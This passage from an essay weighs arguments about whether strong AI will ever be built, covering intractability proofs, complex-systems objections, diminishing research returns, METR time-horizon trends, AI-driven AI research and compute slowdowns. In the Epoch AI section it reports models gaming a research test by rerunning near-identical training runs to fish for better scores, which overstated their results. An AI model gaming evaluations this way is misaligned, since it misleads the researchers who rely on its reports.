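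They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by machine learning and has ideal conditions for it. The engineer can draw samples from a source that pairs situations with what people do in them. The samples contain no errors or bias, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so *n* measures how complex situations can be. The engineer has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that meets this condition:

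Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation *s*, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do there, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. Choosing at random succeeds with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program must do slightly better than that. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed *d*. The method need not succeed every time, but its chance of success must be non-negligible in the same sense.

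This is a very low standard, which is meant to make the result stronger. The proof then links the engineer's task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. The puzzle supplies samples, each a string of *n* bits with a label of 0 or 1. It comes with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of limited length predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable.
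2. Suppose that a fast method for the engineer's task exists.
3. Give that method the puzzle's samples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. It returns a program.
4. Test the program on fresh samples. Repeat the whole procedure a reasonable number of times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

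Every step is fast, so the procedure would solve an intractable puzzle quickly. That is a contradiction, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for the engineer's task can exist.

They direct this result at people who call AGI inevitable. They argue that claiming a search is bound to succeed in practice requires a tractable procedure for it, and they have proved that there is none. They conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", which look human-like until somebody tests them rigorously. They also don't think engineers could avoid this problem by modelling one mental capacity at a time, since a tractable way to build the parts and join them would be a tractable way to build the whole.

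The stated horizon is a few decades, but an obstacle of this kind would still be there after centuries. Suppose the work doubles with each extra bit needed to describe a situation, and a computer performs a billion billion steps a second. A situation that takes 60 bits to describe would then need about one second, and one that takes 120 bits would need about 40 billion years. Waiting for computers a thousand times faster would make it possible to handle only ten more bits in the same time.

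The proof that the puzzle is intractable depends on an assumption. It shows that the puzzle is NP-hard, and almost all computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution. Few critics would base their case on the fact that this assumption is unproved.

### What the proof assumes about people

The more serious problem is where the samples come from. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues describe the source as human behaviour when they introduce the task, but their proof allows any source that a fast process can sample from. The proof depends on this broader definition because step 3 gives the learning method samples from an artificial puzzle. A method that learned human behaviour very well might still fail on the puzzle, and there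 would be no contradiction.

Van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no fast method can learn from every such source. Computer scientists have long known that some easily computed functions are not learnable. To show that AGI by learning is intractable, one would have to prove that human behaviour in particular is among the hard cases.

Guerzhoy shows the gap by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can tractably learn to classify those photographs, which machines learned to do years ago. It would even rule out tractably learning to sort pictures into bright and dark ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its general type are hard, when that puzzle may have a structure that makes it easy.

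Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning method with the right built-in preferences, or inductive biases, can exploit these regularities. For example, networks designed for images learn from natural pictures much more easily than an unguided search would.

Van Rooij has answered that the source is not wholly arbitrary, since a fast process must be able to generate its samples. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes too little. It still allows sources in which a cryptographic function scrambles each situation into a behaviour, and nobody has shown that people act like that. Some algorithms that people can carry out are very hard to infer from their results, and one might try to repair the proof with this fact. But people usually carry out such algorithms with pen and paper, and a learner that sees the intermediate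 steps has an easier task. One can always make learning impossible by hiding something essential, such as the key to a secret code, but we learn little about intelligence from that.

He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. His criticism seems decisive against the theorem as a proof about AGI, but it leaves open whether the task is hard.

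Children are some evidence that the problem is not hopeless for every learner, since they learn to behave like humans from far fewer samples than the engineer may draw. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a child starts with an inherited brain, and that finding such a starting point is the hard part. But evolution produced one without solving the engineer's problem, because creatures only had to cope well enough, not match an existing record of behaviour. Strong AI is also a broader target than human likeness, because it need not do the tasks in the way people would. So even a repaired proof would not rule out machines that learn by trial and error or copy the brain's internal structure.

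### Complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the broader claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI. The essay defends their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022. They are materialists, but they argue that a computer can only carry out algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of the human mind.

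Proponents of this view hold it because they see people, and the world they live in, as complex systems. By this they mean systems that evolve, depend on context, exchange energy with their surroundings and have no stable set of possible states. They argue that mathematics can describe such systems only partly and for limited purposes, so even a faster computer would lack an adequate model of them.

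The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run matches the average over many separate runs. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, yet a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 each on average, while the median player has about 50 cents. A few enormous winnings account for the difference, so the average is a very poor guide to what will happen to any one player.

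They argue that machine learning has a similar weakness. A system trained on past data is guaranteed to perform well only if future cases come from the same distribution as that data. Human life keeps producing new kinds of cases, so the guarantee never applies, and a high score on a test drawn from old data does not show that the system can cope with new kinds of cases.

Landgrebe and Smith add that many test scores are unreliable. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions from memory. On a harder test with code that was not public, leading models scored about 23% at its release, compared with more than 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the newer test's difficulty explains part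 of this gap, that models have made measurable progress on cleaner tests, and that bad tests do not prove their thesis.

They predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training. The machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which VentureBeat reported in November 2026, counts against this, because the AI systems that helped produce the proof could not have been trained on it. They could reasonably reply that mathematics has fixed rules and that their claim is about open-ended situations. The Stockholm café that lost most of its money under an AI manager is closer to that kind of situation. But their claim covers every machine that anyone will ever build, and the café shows only what one system could not do in 2026.

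The argument for that larger claim has a gap, because the lack of a guarantee does not mean that a system will fail. People have no guarantee in new situations either, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds well to them "without any preparation". If the brain is a physical system, then a physical system can do this without anybody having written down a mathematical model of it, because brains evolved without one. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that engineers can build a machine with the same abilities only by first modelling the brain, and their case against modelling the brain does not establish that.

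The same gap appears in their reply to people who argue from physics that a computer could simulate a brain. They fairly point out that the simulation would need the exact state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They also object that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path of an unpredictable system and would not forecast the world around it. But people manage without forecasting the world, and one such path would be one person's thinking. A machine that thought as well as one person would be a large step towards strong AI.

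### Turing's Wager

The mathematician Alan Turing gave a much older reason to doubt that anyone could work out the rules of a mind. His 1950 paper on machine intelligence described a small program he had written for the computer at Manchester. Given a sixteen-digit number, the program replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to an untried number, and suggested that even a thousand years would not be enough. Later writers call this Turing's Wager and apply it to the brain. They argue that if nobody can work out a short program from its behaviour in a thousand years, nobody will work out the brain's program either.

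Turing was defending machine intelligence against the argument that humans could not be machines because no set of rules seemed to govern everything they did. He replied that the rules might exist even if nobody could find them, as with his program.

This difficulty now has a more formal version. According to *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025), Patricia Rich and colleagues proved in 2021 that inferring the function or algorithm behind observed behaviour is NP-hard when the explanation has a length limit, and uncomputable when it has none. This holds even if the mind being studied works by fast and simple computations. Like van Rooij's theorem, on which Rich also worked, this result concerns a general class of problems. It does not show that the human brain is one of the hard cases.

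The Wager is a weaker objection to brain emulation than it first appears, because it applies to an investigator who sees only inputs and outputs. An engineer who could open the Manchester computer and read its memory would have recovered the program in an afternoon. Emulation likewise depends on examining the brain's cells and connections, and Chalmers assumes in his rough schedule, which ends around 2300, that scientists will do this in detail.

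Emulating a brain depends on how much of it scientists can observe. Common brain scans average over many thousands of cells, and even a detailed map of connections leaves out how each cell behaves. In 2009 Henry Markram, who directed a large brain simulation project, said that people could build a human brain within ten years, but they did not. If measurement stays too coarse, scientists have to infer the missing parts from behaviour, and the Wager applies to those parts. This could delay emulation well beyond 2300.

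It would not delay other routes to strong AI in the same way. A complete working copy of the brain would give us strong AI, but people can build strong AI without one. Evolution produced minds without anyone working out the rules of an existing one, and developers train today's models without writing down the rules those models follow.

### Lowering the ceiling

For a reader who finds some of these arguments plausible but unproven, the maximum cumulative probability of strong AI is 100% minus the probability they give to its being impossible. If they give that a 10% probability, for example, the maximum is 90%.

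The weight given to this view should be the probability that nobody can build strong AI by any route, which is usually smaller than the probability that an argument is right about its own subject. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that somebody will repair van Rooij's proof, and a 25% chance that every other route would fail if they did. That lowers the ceiling on the probability of strong AI by 5 percentage points. Searle's argument does not lower the ceiling. Penrose's mainly lowers the yearly chance in the near future, unless the reader also thinks that engineers could never use the physics he has in mind. For strong dualism, or Landgrebe and Smith's full thesis, the reader would subtract the whole probability they give it.

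Two arguments may both be right, so these weights can overlap, and their sum is the largest reduction the arguments could justify together. If the question is about centuries, the sum should also include the weight given to extreme difficulty, because a chance that needs millions of years to build up adds almost nothing in that time.

Reasonable people will give these arguments different weights, and a low weight is easy to defend because most of the arguments leave many routes to strong AI open. But a person who puts the long-run probability of strong AI at 99% has only 1% left to cover all of the arguments together, plus every disaster or ban that might end the work first.

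## The view that continued progress is assumed and not shown

A person can reject every argument that strong AI is impossible and still think that nobody has shown it will come. The argument from time moves from a record of improvement to a claim about the future:

1. AI systems have improved for decades.
2. If people keep working on them, the systems will keep improving until somebody has built strong AI.
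3. So if people keep working for long enough, somebody will build strong AI.

Critics accept the first statement and agree that the third follows from the second, but they deny that the first gives enough reason to believe the second. The progress so far is equally consistent with AI improving until it reaches human level and with AI leveling off below that.

This objection concerns the reasoning and leaves the probability of strong AI open, so someone who accepts it might still put the chance at 70% on other grounds. It also applies to predictions that progress will stop, since the past doesn't establish that either. No record guarantees anything about the future, but we still expect a bridge that has stood for fifty years to stand tomorrow. So critics need particular reasons to think that AI's record is a poor guide. They point out that trends in technology often end, that getting better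 at some tasks may not bring strong AI any closer, and that each improvement may take more resources than the one before.

### Trends that end

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses world population to warn against assuming that fast growth will continue. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite in 2026. By 2019, the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

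Defenders of the argument from time can reply that they need only continued effort, not a continued trend. If some ability of AI systems starts doubling every few years instead of every few months, strong AI is delayed but not prevented. This is a good answer to critics who only list broken trends. It is also what Harris had in mind when he said that any progress is enough.

But continued effort is not always enough either. Suppose an AI system scores 50 on a scale where humans score 100, and gains 10 points in the first year. People work on it just as hard every year after that, but each year's gain is smaller than the last. Whether the system ever reaches 100 then depends on how quickly the gains shrink.

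| Yearly gains | Score after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is 0.7 of the last (10, 7, 4.9, …) | 77.7 | 82.4 | 83.3 | Stops near 83 |
| Each is 0.85 of the last (10, 8.5, 7.2, …) | 87.1 | 103.5 | 114.1 | Passes 100 in the ninth year |
| 10 divided by the year number (10, 5, 3.3, …) | 72.8 | 79.3 | 86.0 | Passes 100 in year 83 |

In the top row, progress never stops, but strong AI never arrives. The dividing line in this example is a ratio of 0.8. At 0.79 the system levels off just below 98, and at 0.81 it passes 100 in the fifteenth year, so a difference too small for anyone to measure determines whether strong AI ever arrives.

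Early scores can also mislead an observer about which system will reach 100. After five years, the system that never reaches 100 is almost five points ahead of the one that gets there in year 83, and it stays ahead until the fifteenth year.

The reply therefore depends on more than continued effort. The yearly gains from that effort must also not shrink too fast, and a record of steady work cannot establish that by itself. The gains may not shrink at all, and in recent years they seem to have grown. But a defender who wants near certainty has to rule out the top row for all future years.

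### Better at what?

Even steady gains would not bring strong AI closer if they were gains in the wrong thing. In 2012 Dreyfus accused optimists about AI of the "first-step fallacy", a phrase he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People commit the fallacy when they treat a limited early success as the first step towards a goal and take for granted that more steps of the same kind will reach it.

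Dreyfus concluded that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI. He argued that it makes no sense to say anyone has covered part of a route if nobody knows the route exists. This objection goes deeper than the complaint about trends, because a trend could continue at the same pace for centuries and never lead to strong AI.

One partial reply depends on defining strong AI by tasks. Climbing a hill completes no part of reaching the sky, but a machine that translates, writes programs and proves theorems already does some of what "virtually any cognitive task" covers, so it meets part of the definition. But meeting part of the definition doesn't by itself lead to meeting the rest. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since the 1940s, and more arithmetic would not have produced strong AI.

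A more informative test is whether one method keeps improving on many different kinds of task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks these systems can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that these lengths have grown exponentially in several domains besides software, although they differ greatly between domains. This growth fits better with broad progress on tasks whose results are easy to check than with progress in one isolated area.

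The tasks that remain difficult are roughly the ones Dreyfus would have picked, because they depend on a sense of what matters in a situation. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports these results and gives a likely reason. Developers have made models better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well when a computer can check the answer, and much less well when success is vague or takes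 years to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

Still, models have also improved at messier work. The research group Epoch AI gave them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average. In a colleague's earlier, similar test with fewer tasks, AI had failed all of them. The two sets of tasks differ, so comparing them doesn't measure progress precisely, but the result counts against the idea that all the improvement is on tasks with checkable answers.

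For the next few years, Dreyfus's objection mainly gives a reason to expect uneven progress. Over a century it loses some force, since researchers who had taken the wrong approach would have time to try another. They would still need some sign that their approach was wrong, and rising scores may hide it.

### The rising cost of ideas

The remaining complaint concerns what progress costs. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) split the growth that comes from new ideas into two factors:

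growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means how much growth each researcher produces. The economists looked at a range of industries, products and firms, and found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's law. Chip makers kept doubling the density of their chips, but doing so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The blog Nintil points out that the method takes the progress as given and measures how much more research effort it requires, so it doesn't depend on showing a slowdown. Boeing and Hünermund later applied the method outside the United States and found that ideas were getting harder to find there too.

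Thorstad adds examples from other fields. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15%. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people first catch the easy fish in the shallows and each later fish takes longer to catch.

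In the cases that Bloom and colleagues studied, exponential growth continued because people put in enough extra effort to offset falling productivity, so none of this shows that progress stops. But the argument from time has to assume more than "undiminished effort" in the ordinary sense of the same number of people working just as hard. That would not have sustained the trend, which involved an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers between 1971 and 2014, the period Thorstad gives, or an average of almost 7% a year.

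How much progress a constant number of researchers would have made depends on why ideas get harder to find. Suppose each advance makes the next one harder, as in the fishing picture. If density doubled about every two years over that period, each doubling needed about 14% more research than the one before. With no more researchers than in 2014, and leaving physical limits aside, ten further doublings would take about 40 years instead of 20, and twenty would take about 190 years instead of 40. Progress of this kind slows sharply but never reaches a limit. It behaves like the sequence 10, 5, 3.3 and so on, because slower progress also makes the difficulty rise more slowly.

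If research productivity falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of what researchers achieve, then a constant number of researchers will produce gains that shrink by a fixed ratio, and the total gain has a limit. This assumption fits less well with the idea that research gets harder because the easy discoveries have already been made, since discoveries don't become scarcer in a year when nobody makes any. So the evidence that progress takes increasing effort is a stronger objection to "strong AI within centuries" than to "strong AI eventually", unless there are no more discoveries left to make at some point.

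Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He uses these findings only to dispute the claim that they would then quickly become far more intelligent than any person. He even allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Anyone using his argument against strong AI therefore has to show that strong AI is much further away than that, which looked easier to argue in 2022 than it does now.

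The usual reply to the objection that progress takes ever more research effort is that AI may do the research itself. Thorstad anticipated this reply, and argues that the increasing difficulty is a feature of the problems, so it would remain whoever worked on them. That seems right, but it concerns only research productivity, and the equation also includes the number of researchers. If the number of human researchers grew by almost 7% a year for another century, there would be about 830 times as many as today. There will never be that many people to hire, but it might be possible to run that many copies of a program. AI researchers could sustain progress without making ideas easier to find if they were numerous and cheap enough to make up for the difficulty, as extra chip engineers did for forty years.

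Thorstad also warns of bottlenecks. If one can speed up nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm without limit, but not the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Research has the same limitation, because an AI that writes code instantly still has to wait for the experiment to finish, and perhaps for a person to decide whether the result is interesting. Choosing better experiments would help, because a laboratory would then learn more from experiments on the same machines.

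The reply also risks being circular. An AI that could do all of AI research would already be close to strong AI, so one cannot assume such a system to show that strong AI will come. Claiming that systems well short of strong AI can speed up work on their successors is not circular, and people have begun to measure whether they do.

### Evidence from recent trends

Most discussion of whether AI progress is continuing refers to one graph. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first has skilled professionals do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

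p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance that the model completes a task that takes a human expert time t, b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which the chance is one half. So a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The model may need far less than two hours, because the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works.

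In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026) reports that the best time horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 (GPT-3.5) to about 4 minutes in 2023 (GPT-4), about 40 minutes in 2024 (o1), about 6 hours in 2025 (GPT-5.2) and about 12 hours by the spring of 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6). METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks, put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

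Even people who follow the graph closely have underestimated progress. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

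By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the horizon reliably. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the model fails about half the time. If it passes nearly all of them, its horizon is beyond the longest tasks and has to be extrapolated. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The revised set had 228 tasks, of which 31 were supposed to take at least eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in June METR (2026) declined to treat any of its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement.

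The November update added much longer tasks. With these, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, according to figures from The Information that Faisal (2026) repeats in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. That is about a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from earlier in 2026, reported the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

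If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. At the older pace of doubling every seven months, it will take a little over three years. This is good evidence that AI systems will do much longer software tasks by the end of the decade, since even halving the pace would only delay it. It is weaker evidence about strong AI, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and says that models do worse on messier tasks.

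The graph is almost no help in predicting the next century. Doubling every 3.6 months for a hundred years would mean 333 doublings, which would multiply the horizon by a number with 101 digits, and nobody expects that. The trend will end at some point, and the argument from time works only if it ends above human level. METR explains why the data cannot settle whether it will. A logistic curve, which rises fast and then levels off, looks like an exponential in its early part. Fitting the curve to that part alone means that tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. METR has seen no slowing, so it cannot estimate where a ceiling might be.

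There is also some doubt about what the horizon measures. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. If he is right, some of the rapid rise up to 2024 was easier to achieve than it looked, and the later rise was harder.

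Other measures have a similar problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to measure AI progress as a whole by combining scores on more than forty benchmarks, as Clark explains, and the top score has kept rising since 2022. This evidence is broader than METR's and makes it less likely that the improvement is confined to software. But Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such measure has a proper scale. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but one more point on a benchmark might reflect a trivial improvement or an enormous one. He argues that nobody can therefore say whether AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall".

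Lewis's point counts against both sides. The example in which a system climbed from 50 towards 100 relied on the kind of scale that he says does not exist. So neither critics nor defenders can use the index to show whether gains are shrinking. The index does support the more modest claim that new models have regularly been better than old ones at a wide range of tasks. That is a reason to expect better models next year, but not to expect any particular result in 2100.

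Some of the people building these systems also describe their expectations as assumptions. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. They focus on foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems trained by gradient descent, and they list their beliefs about how AGI will develop as background assumptions. Under the current paradigm, broadly interpreted, they see no fundamental blockers that would limit AI systems to human-level abilities. They find it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030, and they rely on progress being roughly continuous, without large jumps when compute and research effort grow gradually.

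Shah and colleagues have reasonable grounds for assuming continued progress when they plan safety research. Safety methods need to be ready if AGI comes soon, and they have to fit the systems that companies build now. The plan also covers only abilities that could arise over the next few increases in scale, and leaves more powerful systems for later. But Shah and colleagues do not claim to have shown that nothing will block progress, only that they see no blocker, so anyone who quotes them in support of near certainty is using a planning assumption as a forecast.

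### Evidence from AI doing AI research

If AI can take over AI research, effort could grow fast enough to outweigh rising costs. In early November 2026, METR published a study of how much this was already happening at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help.

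This is the most direct evidence against the claim that AI research is becoming too expensive to continue, but METR had no decisive evidence about the cause of the acceleration, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Faster progress also doesn't imply that ideas have become easier to find. To judge that in the terms of Bloom and colleagues, one would have to know how much research inputs grew in the same period. If Anthropic had tripled its research effort to double its pace, research productivity would have fallen by a third. The published study is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot easily calculate this.

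Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a whole research project, and found the results underwhelming. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which two models tried to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its approach made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 failed to improve performance.

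Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described some of these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A laboratory that used such an assistant would have to check all of the assistant's work, which would take up the human time that automation is supposed to save. Newer models that probably knew the published method from their training did better but still could not fully match it. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as having them.

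The test is demanding in one respect, because Epoch chose a human method that worked well enough to publish, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably don't work that well. Owen and Bye also rely on a single invention, and they note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

A separate study compared agents with researchers by giving the agents the central questions of two newly finished, unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, argues that the more common tests reveal little about research as a whole because they cover narrow tasks with easily checked answers. Two papers are a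 very small sample, but the outcome is consistent with Epoch's result and with METR's finding that models could not design useful tests.

The kinds of improvement that AI finds may show a similar difference. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how an AI system sped up a piece of code used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, by more than 15% compared with the best human versions. An expert judged that its strategy resembled that of the best humans "but executed better". The post counts Muon among the deeper contributions. A person developed this training technique through original research, and it cut the training time of a small language model by 21%. AI systems seem to be very good at improving on approaches that people have already found. They have less of a record of finding new ones, although some of the mathematics of the past few months suggests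 that this is changing.

AI will likely speed up AI research over the next few years, since it already does much of the engineering and no one has found a reason for that to reverse. How far this will go is less clear. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in its *Technical primer* that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that there are reasons progress could slow as well as speed up. Specialists at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far automation could go, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) traces their disagreement to different assumptions.

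Over a century, AI's ability to do research matters more than any current trend, because it could remove the need for an ever-growing number of human researchers. If AI systems learn to do the remaining parts of the work, research effort can grow as long as people can supply the chips, power and money to run them. If they don't, the number of researchers will eventually stop growing and, judging by the chip figures, an advance that now takes decades could take centuries.

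## The view that the chance is highest now and falls later

A slowdown in AI improvement is enough to make strong AI less likely from one year to the next. In *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, expects such a slowdown around 2030, unless AI has by then become powerful enough to prevent it. He attributes recent progress to more compute and better algorithms, and argues that both depend on resources that cannot keep growing at their present pace.

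By his figures, developers had been increasing the compute used to train their leading models more than fourfold each year. Researchers had also been finding better algorithms, which cut the compute needed for a given result tenfold every two years. Multiplying the two trends gives growth of about twelvefold a year in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

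Todd thinks AI progress follows the growth of inputs such as compute rather than the passage of time. He therefore doubts that strong AI is as likely to come in the 2040s as in the early 2030s, even if nobody knows when it will come. Strong AI might need ten times today's effective compute or ten thousand times. A year in which compute quadruples covers much more of that range than a year in which it grows by 30%. At 30% a year, quadrupling takes more than five years.

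In 2025 Todd expected several limits to arrive close together:

- **Money.** By 2028 a single training run might cost $10 billion, which Google, Microsoft or Meta could afford. The next tenfold increase would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the one after that trillions.
- **Electricity.** At the rate at which companies were already buying AI chips, the chips would use about 4% of American electricity by 2028. Ten times as many would use about 40%.
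- **Chips.** TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably make five times as many by using factory capacity that then served mobile phones. Making fifty times as many would be a huge challenge.
- **People.** OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees to about 3,000 in four years. At that pace it would need 300,000 by 2033.

He concluded that growth would probably slow between 2028 and 2032. By then, either AI would earn enough money and do enough research to keep progress going, or progress would slow considerably. He put the odds at roughly even, but said his estimate for the first outcome varied between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

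Todd was mainly forecasting AI that can contribute substantially to AI research. He thought it might take longer to develop AI that can do almost all remote work more cheaply than people. If so, the yearly chance of strong AI could peak some years after compute growth peaks.

### A yearly chance that peaks

Suppose the yearly chance of strong AI is 8% for five years and 1% after that. These numbers are invented, though 8% a year falls within Todd's range. The cumulative probability reaches 34% after five years and keeps rising, but it takes another 47 years to reach 59%. If the yearly chance had stayed at 8%, the cumulative probability would have passed 59% in the eleventh year.

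So a person can hold that more time makes strong AI more likely and also that the chance is highest early on. The chance of success is 34% in the first five years and, if strong AI hasn't arrived by then, 5% in the next five.

Whether success is certain in the end depends on how the annual chance changes in later years. If it stays at 1%, the cumulative probability passes 99% after about 420 years, but if it starts at 1% and shrinks by 5% of its value each year, the cumulative probability never passes about 46%. Todd's argument gives a reason to expect a drop around 2030, but little guidance about which of these patterns would follow.

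In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) suggests that the chance of AGI peaks early. He thinks 2028 to 2032 could be a make-or-break period, because by the end of it the industry will have already diverted most of the chips, electricity and technical staff it can from other uses. If AGI has not come by then, he thinks people would "almost certainly" still develop it eventually, but more slowly, by building more chip factories and making better chips.

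The drop may be smaller than this view suggests. If compute and staff levelled off in 2032, researchers would still have far more of both every year than they have now, and they could spend decades trying new ideas. If strong AI depends mainly on an idea that a large, steady research effort has a steady chance of finding, the yearly chance would level off when compute and staff did, at a higher value than today's. It would fall only if most of the chance came from growth itself, through training systems much larger than any before them. Todd believes that slower growth in compute would also make new approaches less likely, because researchers need compute to test them. That seems right for approaches whose benefits appear only at large scale, but less so for ideas that researchers can test with little compute.

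### From compute to task length

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would matter. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

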